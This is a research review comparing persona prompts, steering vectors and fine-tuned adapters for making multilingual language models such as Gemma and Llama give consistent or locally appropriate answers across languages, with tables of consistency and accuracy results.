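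The evidence for longer descriptions is weak and comes from professions rather than nationalities. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, gave Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, expert roles of three lengths. The short one began "You are an expert in the field of anatomy", and the longest also listed organ systems and the kinds of knowledge an anatomist has. They tested the roles on seven exam subjects in which the short role had made the model less accurate than no role. On average, the short role lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, the medium one by 1.9 and the long one by 0.7.

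Adding detail to the role mostly reversed losses that the role itself had caused. With the long version, the model scored higher than it did without a role in only two of the seven subjects. On human ageing, the medium role removed a four-point loss, and the long one brought back three points of it. Some of the recovery was likely luck, because the researchers had selected subjects in which the short role did badly, and with about 100 questions per subject, a four-point change is only about four questions.

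*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, gives a reason to keep the instruction short. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues generated 10,000 short pieces of instruction in ten categories, including roles, writing styles, emotional appeals and requests to reason step by step, and combined them at random into 1,000 prompts. They tested these prompts on three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi.

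They scored each prompt on four measures:

- average accuracy over the five languages
- how much accuracy varied between languages
- consistency, the share of questions that got the same answer in all five languages
- how much the length of answers varied between languages, as a rough sign of whether the model reasons similarly in each

Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or raised the stakes, for example with "This is important to my career", tended to do better on the first three measures. Roles were associated with lower accuracy, lower consistency and more uneven accuracy between languages. Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and found that a role sometimes led the model to put staying in character ahead of the task.

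Assigning the model a role was associated with a small drop in accuracy. The drop was three times as large for instructions about style and eight times as large for instructions about mixing languages, such as translating the question into several languages first. Most of the roles were occupations, such as mathematician or supervisor, and most of the questions had the same right answer everywhere. The study therefore measures how much role-play reduces accuracy on questions that a national persona isn't supposed to affect, but not how much it helps on others. Its results still suggest leaving extras out of the persona instruction, such as a local tone of voice or a request to think in two languages.

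Zhang and colleagues then had a program search for better prompts. The prompts it found improved all four measures by 5% to 10% overall and were typically shorter and cleaner than the random ones. But the gains were uneven. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more accurate, but the share of problems it answered identically in all five languages fell from 2.7% to 1.1%.

### System message or user message

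Chat models usually accept a system message, which holds standing instructions that a developer sets before the conversation, and user messages, which hold what the user types. Manev put the persona at the start of the system message, while Veselovsky and colleagues put "I live in Turkey" directly before the question. Neither study tested the same words in both places, so their results don't show whether position matters.

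A persona in the system message applies to every question in the conversation, including those about capitals and drug doses, whose answers it shouldn't change. A user can instead include the persona only in messages with questions that depend on the country. Users would therefore naturally write "I live in", and developers "The user lives in". A developer who serves people in several countries could fill in the country from each user's settings instead of guessing it from the language.

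### The language of the instruction itself

Someone who wants Bulgarian answers to English questions could write the persona in either language. Manev wrote it in English. If the questions come in several languages, a developer has to decide whether to translate the persona for each.

For widely spoken languages, the language of the prompt seems to make little difference. Zhang and colleagues ran their 1,000 prompts once in English and once translated into the language of the question. Average accuracy was 50.3% with English prompts and 51.0% with translated ones, and consistency was 26.5% and 26.8% respectively. Accuracy varied more between languages with the English prompts, and the difference was small but statistically significant. One English instruction is easier to maintain than a translation for each language, and the loss is probably acceptable for most uses.

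An English instruction doesn't necessarily make a model reason in English. With the best prompts from the automatic search, all in English, the models did 95% of their reasoning on Spanish questions in Spanish. On Hindi questions, they did 71% in Hindi and most of the rest in English.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the reverse case, with questions in English and the role in another language. They translated the same expert role into eight languages and gave it to six open models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and on MMLU-Redux, a version with faulty questions removed. These are some of the results on MMLU-Redux, as percentages of correct answers:

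| Model | No role | English role | Chinese role | Malay role | Khmer role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.9 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 24.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 47.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.6 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.4 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |

Writing the role in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU to 33.3%, from 61.8% with the English role. Mistral lost about six points on each test. Malay caused no similar drop on MMLU-Redux, and the Qwen models performed well with Khmer. They did worst with Chinese, although it makes up a large part of their training text. So the amount of text available in a language is a poor guide to how well an instruction in that language will work.

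Llama's 24.9% is about what random guessing among four options would produce, which suggests that the model was no longer doing the task. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that switching languages mid-prompt can cause problems by itself, so the drop doesn't show that Llama misinterpreted the role. Still, a developer who writes a persona in Khmer to make it more authentic could ruin the answers. The study doesn't show what would happen if the questions were also in Khmer.

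The researchers also gave the model the same role in several languages, one version after another. This beat a single English role for all six models on both exams. A longer, repetitive prompt might help regardless of language, so they added a control that repeated the role in one language. The mixed version beat the best single language in 11 of 12 comparisons. On MMLU it led by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but on MMLU-Redux the two methods were within 0.3 points for all four Qwen models, so nearly all of the gain there came from repetition. Mixing languages seems to help beyond repetition on exam questions, but it isn't clear that this would carry over to a persona from Bulgaria.

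### Checking whether the wording matters

Manev used only one persona template, so the results may not hold if a user shortens it or changes "typical person" to "native speaker". Veselovsky and colleagues point out the same limitation in their own prompts, such as "I live in Turkey".

The remedy is to write several paraphrases of the instruction, perhaps five, and run each one repeatedly on the same questions. "I live in Bulgaria" and "My home is in Bulgaria" are paraphrases, but "You are Bulgarian" is a different request and needs its own set.

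The test also needs an irrelevant persona as a control. If the target is Bulgarian answers, replacing Bulgaria with Norway in the same sentences shows how much of the change comes from naming any foreign country. A statement that names no country, such as "I have a garden", shows how much comes from adding any text.

As an invented example, suppose the distance between a model's English and Bulgarian answers is 0.50 with no persona. Five wordings of a Bulgarian persona reduce it to 0.40 on average, with a range of 0.34 to 0.47. Five wordings of a Norwegian persona reduce it to 0.46 on average. The Bulgarian persona has then reduced the distance by 0.10, but 0.04 of that is not specific to Bulgarian. The weakest Bulgarian wording is no better than the average Norwegian one. Reporting only the best result, 0.34, would hide this. A developer who wants to use that wording should test it again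 on new questions, since part of its lead is probably luck.

Resck and colleagues show how to report such a range, although theirs covers nationalities rather than paraphrases. For each model, they give the lowest, average and highest score over eight personas. Qwen 2.5 3B had a kappa of 0.309 across eight languages without a persona and averaged 0.324 with one, ranging from 0.295 with the Indonesian persona to 0.360 with the American one. Testing only the American persona would have shown more than three times the average gain, and testing only the Indonesian one would have shown a loss. Ranges widen as the number of wordings or personas grows, so researchers should state how many they tested.

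The wording that works best on one model may not work best on another. Zhang and colleagues ranked the same prompts on five sizes of Qwen 2.5. The rankings had a correlation of 0.70 between the 7B and 14B models, but only 0.25 between the smallest model (1.5B) and the largest (32B), where 1 would mean the same order. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore run the whole check again.

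## Moving English answers towards another language: persona, steering and fine-tuning compared

In July 2026, Manev compared a persona prompt, steering and two fine-tuned adapters as ways to move a model's English answers towards its German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. On facts where the languages disagreed, the persona did about as well as steering and the better adapter. The persona did best overall because of two other tests, on ordinary facts and everyday customs, but it started with a large advantage on the customs test.

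### The questions and the gap between languages

Manev began with KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages that Wang and colleagues had built for their layer-by-layer study. KLAR has no German or Bulgarian, and it leaves out kinds of question with several correct answers because its makers wanted to mark each answer right or wrong. Manev wanted those kinds of question, where a model might prefer one correct answer in English and another in Bulgarian.

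The new set covers seven kinds of fact: capital cities, people's citizenship, occupation, religion and languages, and cities and countries of origin. For example, it lists France as a citizenship of the chess champion Boris Spassky. Having found wrong answers and faulty translations in KLAR, Manev checked every answer against Wikidata, a public database of facts, and reviewed the translations by hand. The set is in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean.

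Before changing anything, Manev put the questions to four open-weight models in all six languages. The average distance between the answers in two languages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. Occupations had the largest distance, with cities of origin (0.40) and religion (0.36) close behind. The pattern was the same at both temperatures, and Manev takes this as a sign that it isn't sampling noise. However, small samples inflate the distances at any temperature.

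Testing the interventions took thousands of runs, so Manev tried them on only one of the four models, Gemma 3 12B. It needed little enough computing power to run that often, followed instructions well in several languages, and was measurably inconsistent. At this stage Manev also dropped Swedish, which was too similar to German, and Korean, because Gemma splits Korean text into tokens so differently that steering might have failed for that reason alone. Dropping Korean may have left out the hardest case, since it was in the pair that differed most.

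### The four interventions

The persona, one fixed instruction with the country filled in, needed no preparation.

Manev built pairs of target-language and English answers in three ways, and used them for steering and to train the first adapter. Suppose Gemma answers sometimes "actor" and sometimes "singer" when asked in English what a certain performer does, and "singer" or "dancer" when asked in Bulgarian.

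- The strict version pairs only answers that appear in one language and not the other, and drops any subject for which the two languages share an answer. It would drop this performer, because both languages produce "singer".
- The middle version pairs each Bulgarian answer with each different English one. Here it teaches the model to prefer "singer" to "actor", "dancer" to "actor" and "dancer" to "singer".
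- The broad version also keeps the identical pair, "singer" and "singer".

The version also matters for the persona, even though the persona's wording never changed, because each version had its own test questions. The strict version left about 8 test subjects per language, and the others left about 25.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced the steering method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using it to change general behaviours such as flattering the user or refusing requests. They built each vector from 290 to 1,000 pairs. In two sizes of Llama 2, the vectors worked best when applied somewhat before the middle layer, and strong ones made the text worse.

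Manev tried 15 strengths at each of Gemma's 48 layers, or 720 settings for each combination of language and version, and kept the setting that did best on a separate set of validation questions. The best settings had little in common. For German, they were layer 24 with a strength of 2, layer 40 with a strength of 25 and layer 45 with a strength of 30. Manev concludes that where a preference can be changed depends on the language and the pairs. That may be true, but with so few questions and so many settings, some settings probably came out best by chance.

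Six of the nine winning settings were at layer 40 or later, after the model has done most of its processing of the question. A change that late can make one word more likely than another, but it can do little to change how the model interprets the user's situation. This may be part of why the vectors didn't help with everyday customs.

The first adapter was trained on the same pairs used for steering. Manev trained the second on 50 everyday choices per language, such as what to do with empty bottles, and on none of the disputed facts. The aim was to see whether a general preference for German or Bulgarian customs would carry over to questions about citizenship and religion. All the adapters used the same training settings, so differences between them should come from the data.

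### Results where the languages disagreed

The table gives the average distance between the model's English answers and its answers in the target language. Lower is better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change at the 5% level. Manev does not calculate the last row, which is a simple average of the nine above it.

| Target language and version | No intervention | Persona | Steering | Adapter (facts) | Adapter (customs) |
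|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian, strict | 0.853 | 0.790 | 0.754* | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Bulgarian, middle | 0.583 | 0.490* | 0.504* | 0.501* | 0.522* |
| Bulgarian, broad | 0.484 | 0.394* | 0.473 | 0.479 | 0.458 |
| German, strict | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.644 |
| German, middle | 0.524 | 0.396* | 0.436* | 0.458* | 0.439* |
| German, broad | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.421 | 0.412 | 0.443 |
| Spanish, strict | 0.778 | 0.684 | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.747 |
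| Spanish, middle | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.428 |
| Spanish, broad | 0.423 | 0.468 | 0.433 | 0.348 | 0.413 |
| Average (own arithmetic, not Manev's) | 0.597 | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.548 |

The persona, steering and the adapter trained on facts perform almost equally well. Steering has the lowest average in the strict version, the persona in the middle one and the adapter in the broad one. Target probability mass, the share of answers that the target language favours, also differs little between them. Averaged in the same way, it rises from 0.59 to 0.65 with the persona, 0.64 with both steering and the first adapter, and 0.62 with the second adapter.

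The persona improved eight of the nine rows. The exception was Spanish in the broad version, where the distance grew from 0.423 to 0.468 and the target probability mass fell from 0.778 to 0.737. In the middle version, the same instruction reduced the Spanish distance from 0.466 to 0.411. Only the test subjects differed between the two versions, so a different choice of about 25 subjects was enough to turn a gain into a loss. With this much noise, a gap of 0.003 between two methods is not meaningful.

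Ten of the 36 changes were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Eight of the ten are in two rows, the middle version for Bulgarian and for German, where all four methods succeeded. No method produced a significant change in Spanish, possibly because the Spanish answers started closest to the English ones, or because the tests were too small to detect a change of this size. The persona was from Spain, while the Spanish answers also reflect Latin American text. That mismatch can't fully explain the result, because steering and the first adapter learned from the model's own Spanish answers and had no significant effect either.

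Where all four methods reached significance, the persona didn't have the largest effect. For Bulgarian in the middle version, the common language effect size (0.5 means no difference) was 0.67 for the persona, 0.71 for the adapter trained on customs and 0.74 for steering.

Manev considers the middle version the best training material because the strict one had too few examples and the broad one could present the same answer as both preferred and rejected. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the same conflict can occur in the middle version. In the invented example, "singer" is preferred in one pair and rejected in another. The adapter trained on customs used none of these pairs, yet it too reached significance only in the middle version. This suggests that the test subjects in that version made a change easier to detect.

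Some of the gains might have appeared without any intervention. Manev picked the subjects because their English and target-language answers had differed, and with ten answers per language, some would have differed by chance. For example, suppose the model calls someone an actor half the time and a singer half the time in both languages. Ten English answers might still split eight to two in favour of actor, and ten Bulgarian answers three to seven. The distance would be 0.44, so this person would be included in the test. Ten new English answers, without a persona, would most likely split five to five, which would reduce the distance to 0.17.

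The remedy is to run the unaltered model again on the same subjects and compare each intervention with that second run. Manev reports no such run. The distances in the table give some evidence that the baseline was not just the answers used for selection. In the strict version the two languages should share no answers, so the distance should start at exactly 1, but it starts at 0.78 to 0.85. If Manev took fresh answers for the baseline, luck has already evened out and the gains are real. If the discrepancy comes from how Manev grouped or filtered the answers, the gains remain in doubt. Either way, the problem would affect all four methods about equally, so it hardly changes their ranking.

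Even if we take the result at face value, the persona removed only about 12% of the average distance. Some of the distance comes from sampling noise, which no method could remove, but the persona also left most of the rest.

### Ordinary facts

An intervention that helps with disputed facts could harm answers to other questions. Manev therefore ran each method on the data that the experiments had not used and measured whether the English answers moved closer to the target language or further away. This tests factual preservation, meaning whether answers to ordinary factual questions stay the same. Manev calls it "safety", though it does not involve dangerous requests or refusals.

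| Method | Average change in distance | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | −0.0030 | 0.0034 |
| Steering | +0.0181 | 0.0181 |
| Adapter (facts) | +0.0017 | 0.0019 |
| Adapter (customs) | +0.0009 | 0.0015 |

The adapters disturbed the model least. The persona disturbed it about twice as much, though still very little, and steering disturbed it about five times as much as the persona did. At the higher temperature, steering with the strict pairs made 182 ordinary subjects worse and 36 better for Bulgarian, and 234 worse and 58 better for Spanish.

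The adapters did best in the test of whether answers about ordinary facts stay the same, where any change counts as a disturbance. Manev counts it in the persona's favour that its small changes were mostly towards the target language, but that would be a merit if the aim were to make all answers match the target.

The absolute changes are probably understated. For steering, the two columns are identical, which could not happen if Manev had measured the absolute change for each subject, because some subjects improved while others got worse. The figures are apparently averages over whole conditions, such as Bulgarian with the strict pairs at one temperature. If one fact moves 0.2 closer to the target and another moves 0.2 away, the condition shows no change. So individual facts could have moved by more than the 0.0034 given for the persona.

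The measure also misses some changes. If the persona makes the model replace one wrong capital with another, and the model gives neither answer in Bulgarian, the distance stays the same. The main results compare answer distributions without checking whether the answers are right, so a persona that replaced a correct English answer with an error the model often makes in Bulgarian would score as an improvement. The low figures are good news for anyone who wants to use a persona, since they make widespread damage unlikely, but they don't show that the persona doesn't affect accuracy.

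### Everyday customs

The last test was meant to show whether an intervention changes more than a handful of facts. It has 50 questions for each target country, all in English and addressed to "you". Each question has one option typical of English-speaking countries and one typical of the target country. One question for Germany asks for the standard way to get rid of a dozen empty plastic bottles you have at home. The option typical of English-speaking countries is the household recycling bin, and the German one is a supermarket machine that returns the deposit.

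Without any intervention, Gemma chose the target country's option on 46% of the Bulgarian questions, 32% of the German ones and 20% of the Spanish ones. With the persona, it did so on 86% in each language (43 of 50 questions). Steering and the adapter trained on facts changed the total by at most one question in any language. Manev left out the other adapter because it had been trained on these questions. Sampling ten answers at each of the two temperatures made almost no difference, and with the persona the rate stayed between 85% and 87%.

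This is by far the largest effect in the study. Manev concludes that the persona draws on a general target-language perspective that the model already has, while steering and the adapter rely only on the facts they were tuned on. The test supports a somewhat weaker conclusion.

The questions don't mention where "you" live. Someone who asks in English about empty bottles has given no reason to think of Germany, so Gemma's 32% isn't really a failure rate. The persona adds the missing information and tells the model to rely on what a typical German would consider natural, which is what the questions test. The result shows that Gemma follows this instruction. Steering and the adapter had no comparable hint and would have had to pick up the country from pairs of occupations, religions and citizenships.

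With only two options, a model can also find many of the answers by elimination. A Norwegian persona would probably choose the deposit machine too, since Norwegians return their bottles for a deposit. Manev didn't test a persona from a different country, so it's unclear how much of the rise to 86% is specific to Germany, Spain or Bulgaria.

The questions themselves are also open to doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote them after Manev asked for "highly typical—and occasionally stereotypical" examples, and Manev then reviewed and corrected them. One Spanish question asks what is happening in the shopping district at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday. The Spanish answer is that many small shops have closed for a few hours so people can eat a large meal and rest. A model could get this right from clichés about Spain without knowing much about Spanish shops. The score measures agreement with Gemini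 and one reviewer, and nobody asked people in the three countries what they do.

Finally, this test compares Gemma's English answers with an answer key, whereas the tests on disputed facts compared them with Gemma's own answers in Bulgarian. Manev doesn't report what Gemma chooses when it reads the same questions in Bulgarian, so the test measures persona adherence, not cross-lingual consistency. If Gemma chose the Bulgarian option only half the time when asked in Bulgarian, a persona that raised the English figure to 86% would have widened the gap between its English and Bulgarian answers.

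That may not matter to a developer who wants local answers from an English-language service, and for this purpose the result is encouraging. A three-sentence instruction changed most of the answers that needed changing. In Spanish, at least 33 of the 50 answers changed to the local option.

### Did steering and training get a fair chance?

Manev acknowledges that a small set of disputed facts is probably too narrow to teach a model how people in another country live. Other researchers have had better results with broader material.

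The vectors that Veselovsky and colleagues built from statements of where the user lives carried over better. One made from questions about names also worked on questions about cities, and the vectors worked across languages, perhaps because they captured the country and not particular answers. But broader material doesn't guarantee a large effect. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a competition on cultural knowledge, reports average gains of less than half a percentage point from steering. Steering had no effect at most layers and made the answers worse at some. The best layer depended on the language, question format and prompt wording.

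Broader training can also transfer to everyday culture. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write questions about different cultures and answer each one several times in English and in a local language. For each question, they chose the language whose answers agreed more with each other, picked the most representative answer in that language and translated it into the other. They then trained the model to produce that answer, along with a critique of one of its weaker attempts. The training used 5,007 of these examples and 1,668 general ones, without human labels or stronger models.

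Soegeng and colleagues tested the result on BLEnD, a set of questions about daily life in 16 countries and regions. The average score in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9, and scores improved for all 16. For Spain, the score rose from 52.7 to 61.6. However, scores on two general tests fell by about one point each, and answers in several languages with little training data got worse. In Hausa, for example, the score on questions about Nigeria fell from 24.6 to 21.3. Soegeng and colleagues had adapted their method from earlier work that also used direct preference optimisation, which Manev's adapters relied on entirely, but they left that step out as ineffective.

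Fine-tuning can also improve factual consistency more than small preference-trained adapters do. Liu and colleagues used facts from BMLAMA, on which KLAR is based. Their training raised Gemma 3 4B's consistency with English by 12 to 23 points in each of 16 languages. Their score isn't comparable with Manev's distances, though, and they aimed to make the languages agree rather than to make English follow one of them.

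The persona was also at a disadvantage, because Manev tried only one wording of it but 720 settings for steering. The comparison shows what each method achieved with the effort Manev gave it. On that basis, the persona is the obvious method to try first, because it needed no training data, no access to the model's internals and no search for the best settings.

### How much of the inconsistency is selection?

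Manev's argument for selection, that the persona changed answers without supplying any facts, is largely right for everyday customs. When given the country, Gemma chose the local option 43 times out of 50 (86%), up from 20%, and it can't have learned those customs from the instruction. Elimination and stereotypes may account for some of these answers, but probably not for such a large rise. The evidence is weaker for the disputed facts, where the average change was small and might include some luck. The gap that remained after the persona includes sampling noise and cases where the persona failed to bring out an answer the model had, so it isn't evidence of missing knowledge.

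Stronger evidence for selection comes from work without personas. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models on exam questions in 13 languages. Some questions were about local culture and others were general, and the researchers gave the models both kinds in English and in the local language. They wanted to separate two opposing effects: models usually understand English better, but they may find local knowledge more easily in the local language.

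They gave each model an ability score, θ, for each language and kind of question, and each question a difficulty, b. The model's chance of a correct answer is then:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A question has the same difficulty in both languages, so any difference between them shows up in θ. Subtracting the English ability from the local-language ability gives one gap for cultural questions and another for general questions. The general gap reflects how well the model handles the language. Subtracting it from the cultural gap leaves what Zhang, Fei and colleagues call the knowledge gap:

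knowledge gap = (θ local − θ English on cultural questions) − (θ local − θ English on general questions)

For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the least data, the average gap was −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on general ones, so the knowledge gap was +0.95. If a model got half of the questions of each kind right in English, switching to the local language would lower its accuracy to about 23% on the general questions but only to 43% on the cultural ones. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

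The English versions of the cultural questions also named the country, with an opening such as "In Greece". The local language therefore seems to give access to something that the country's name in English does not, which would limit what a persona in English can achieve. However, the general questions were translated into the local language, while the cultural ones were translated into English. If translation makes a question harder, both would increase the knowledge gap. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

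*We Politely Insist* (2025) found a much larger difference when it tested models on taarof, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness in which, for instance, a guest declines an offer before accepting it. DeepSeek V3 behaved appropriately 36.6% of the time when the prompt was in English and stated that the setting was Iranian, and 68.6% of the time when the prompt was in Persian. Switching to Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 points and Claude 3.5's by 25. Removing the mentions of Iran from the English prompts made hardly any difference to these larger models. They had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but didn't apply it when the prompt was in English. This is a failure of selection, and naming the country did not fix it. A full persona might have done better, since it asks the model to think like a local rather than just mentioning a setting.

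The local language doesn't always give better answers. Before Soegeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, it did better in the local language for only three of the 14 countries and regions where English isn't the main language: Spain, Mexico and South Korea. On questions about Spain, for example, it scored 62.9 in Spanish and 52.7 in English. It did better in English for the other 11, so making its English answers match the local ones could have made them worse.

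Sometimes a model lacks the cultural knowledge in both languages. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models with open-ended questions about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. For six of them, the cultural content was poor whether the prompt was in English or Igbo, with no significant difference in accuracy or richness. The answers were also less fluent in Igbo. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more cultural knowledge when asked in Igbo.

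Manev's three languages have far more training text than Igbo does, so they are favourable cases for a persona. Before writing a persona for a smaller language, a developer should ask the model some questions with known answers in both English and that language. If it gets them wrong in both, selecting better from what the model knows won't help.

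## Keeping one persona's answers the same in eight languages

While Manev tried to change a model's English answers, Resck and colleagues wanted a model to answer the same person consistently across languages. For example, a parent from Mexico who asks about school snacks in Spanish and then in English should get the Mexican answer both times. In the October 2026 version of their study, they compared a persona prompt with three other methods. The persona prompt made answers to multiple-choice questions only slightly more consistent, and training improved consistency more. When models answered in their own words, the difference between the persona prompt and training mostly disappeared.

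### The questions and the methods

The questions come from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote them about everyday life, covering food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. Five people from each place then answered them. On average, only 3.16 of the five gave the most common answer, so people from the same country often disagree about what is typical there.

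In BLEnD's multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other places. One question is about a common snack for preschool children in Assam, in north-eastern India. The options are finger-shaped biscuits (the North Korean answer), jam sandwiches (Algeria), semolina (Assam) and toast (Greece).

Resck and colleagues removed the place names, so that only the language or a persona would hint at a country. They used eight languages and paired each with one country:

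- English with the United States
- Spanish with Mexico
- Chinese with China
- Arabic with Algeria
- Indonesian with Indonesia
- Korean with South Korea
- Greek with Greece
- Persian with Iran

The test had 391 items in each language, but only 79 different questions, each of which could recur with different options. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, translated the options. A check of 240 samples found small discrepancies in about 7% of the translations, which could cause some disagreement between languages.

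The persona prompt consisted of "You are a person from [country]" and an instruction to answer according to that country's norms and common practices. Each model answered in all eight languages under each of the eight personas. The alternatives were steering vectors for the same personas, few-shot prompting with 16 worked examples before the question (two in each language), and a training method called C-3PO. The researchers tried six steering strengths on several groups of layers, but only one wording of the persona prompt.

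### How much the persona helped

The table gives Singleton Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance between the answers in the eight languages. The figures for the persona prompt and steering are averages over the eight personas.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.581 |
| Steering | 0.309 | 0.412 | 0.581 |
| Persona prompt | 0.324 | 0.424 | 0.618 |
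| Few-shot prompting | 0.351 | 0.436 | 0.573 |
| Consensus training (C-3PO) | 0.406 | 0.484 | 0.658 |

The persona raised kappa by 0.015 for the two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, and by 0.037 for Gemma. The researchers recalculated the scores on randomly redrawn questions and found a standard deviation of up to about 0.03. The smaller models' gains are well within this noise, and Gemma's is only slightly outside it. All methods answered the same questions, so some of the noise cancels out in comparisons between them. Even so, the evidence that a persona makes the smaller models more consistent is weak. Training raised kappa by 0.075 to 0.097, about three times the noise.

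Averages also hide differences between personas. Without a persona, Llama gave the same answer in 56.1% of language pairs. The American persona raised this to 60.2%, but the Mexican one lowered it to 55.3%. With Gemma, every persona raised agreement across the eight languages by 0.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

In a few groups of languages, the best persona beat the trained model without a persona, but nobody could have known which persona that would be before seeing the test results. Users also can't choose a persona for its consistency, since someone from Indonesia needs Indonesian answers.

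Few-shot prompting helped the two smaller models more than the persona did, but it slightly lowered Gemma's kappa. Raw agreement scores make few-shot prompting look better than kappa does, because the examples made models repeat the same option letter more often.

The persona produced answers typical of its country more often than steering did. With the persona, Qwen chose such answers 42% of the time, Llama 50% and Gemma 58%. With steering, the models chose them only 29% to 32% of the time. If exactly one of the four options fits the persona, guessing would score 25%, so the steering vectors conveyed little about the country. A perfect score is unrealistic because BLEnD's own respondents often disagreed.

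A persona can get a model to give Mexican answers fairly often, but not necessarily in every language. With a persona, Gemma gave the same answer in all eight languages on only 39% of the items, up from 36% without one. Qwen did so on 11%.

### Smaller languages and the drift towards local answers

Answers agreed less in languages with less text on the web. Without any intervention, Qwen gave matching answers in 60% of pairs among the higher-resource languages and 46% among the lower-resource ones. The gap was smaller for Llama (60% and 55%) and Gemma (72% and 67%). Persona prompting didn't remove the gap in any of the three models.

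The researchers also added languages to the comparison one at a time. Consistency fell when they started with the languages that have the most training text and rose when they started with those that have the least. With only eight languages, they could not tell whether this was caused by the amount of training text or by differences in script, language family or translation quality.

Resck and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the model the answers diverge, recording which country's answer each layer favoured. Later layers increasingly favoured the country associated with the language of the question, such as Indonesia for Indonesian. The shift came at about layers 22 to 25 of 32 in Llama, 30 to 35 of 46 in Gemma and 30 to 31 of 36 in Qwen. Overall agreement between languages jumped at about the same point, so the models seem to arrive at an answer and adapt it to the language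 at the same time.

In Llama, answers from seven of the eight countries gained most when the question was in that country's language. The exception was Algeria, which is unsurprising because Arabic is spoken in many countries. The other two models showed a similar but less regular pattern. All three also leaned towards American answers, including when asked in Arabic.

Resck and colleagues consider this drift a key cause of the inconsistency, but it is probably only part of the explanation. Over all of Llama's layers, a country's answers gained 4.4 percentage points more in its own language than in the others. Even if both languages in a pair drift this far in different directions, that would explain only about 9 points of disagreement, and Llama's answers differed in 44% of pairs. The effect was smaller in Gemma (3.2 points) and Qwen (1.9). Much of the remaining disagreement may come from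 uncertainty, misread questions and imperfect translations, and stating the user's country does little about any of these.

### Training on a consensus

C-3PO uses the model's own answers as training data, so nobody has to decide which answer is right. An earlier method, *CALM* (2025), had done this for questions with a correct answer, on the assumption that the answer most languages agree on is more likely to be right. Resck and colleagues applied the idea to cultural questions, where the vote only determines which answer to make consistent. It works as follows:

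1. Ask the model each training question in all eight languages, without a persona.
2. Take the most common answer as the consensus. Discard the question if there is no single most common answer, which happened with 5% to 11% of questions.
3. For each language, create a pair of answers. The preferred one is the consensus. The rejected one is the model's own answer in that language or, if that already matches the consensus, another option chosen at random.
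4. Drop some questions so that the corrections are spread more evenly over the languages.
5. Train an adapter on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

Suppose the model answers the question about snacks with "toast" in four languages, "jam sandwiches" in Arabic and Indonesian, and "finger-shaped biscuits" in the other two. Toast wins the vote, so the model learns to prefer toast in Arabic and to reject jam sandwiches, although they are the Algerian answer.

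The training set had about 1,000 questions per model after step 4, which gave 8,000 to 9,000 pairs. Manev's adapters used the same kind of training to pull English towards one target language, whereas C-3PO has no target language. Some languages still have to change more than others. The Greek answer needed correcting for 502 of the 1,056 questions in Qwen's training set, and the English answer for 281.

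Most of the headline gains come from comparing models without a persona. People who already use a persona need a different comparison, between the persona before training and the same persona after it. These are the shares of language pairs with matching answers, in percent:

| Condition | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona, before training | 48.2 | 56.1 | 68.6 |
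| No persona, after training | 55.3 | 61.5 | 74.4 |
| Persona, before training | 49.6 | 57.1 | 71.4 |
| Persona, after training | 56.0 | 60.5 | 74.9 |

With a persona, training added 6.4 percentage points for Qwen but only about 3.5 for the other two models. The persona and the training evidently remove some of the same disagreements, so their combined benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits.

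#### Answers without options

The researchers also removed the options and asked for a short phrase instead. They grouped the answers by matching them against word lists, and counted any answer that matched nothing as a disagreement. Training only on choosing between options also made these short answers somewhat more consistent. Consistency improved in 29 of 30 comparisons, although only 12 of the improvements were statistically significant.

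The persona did relatively well in this test. Gemma's kappa was 0.237 with no intervention, 0.283 after training, 0.327 with only a persona prompt and 0.366 with both. For the two smaller models, the persona alone came close to training alone. Llama's kappa was 0.132 with the persona and 0.140 after training, and Qwen's was 0.073 with the persona and 0.079 after training. One possible reason is that a persona narrows what a model might write, while in a multiple-choice test the options already do this.

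With only 79 questions, the exact ranking is uncertain. But chatbot users mostly ask open questions, so the persona's poor multiple-choice results may understate its practical value, at least for larger models.

#### What the training cost

Qwen's fit with the persona and its score on the original BLEnD questions, which name the country, both changed by less than one percentage point. Gemma's fell by 1.6 to 2.5 points on these measures.

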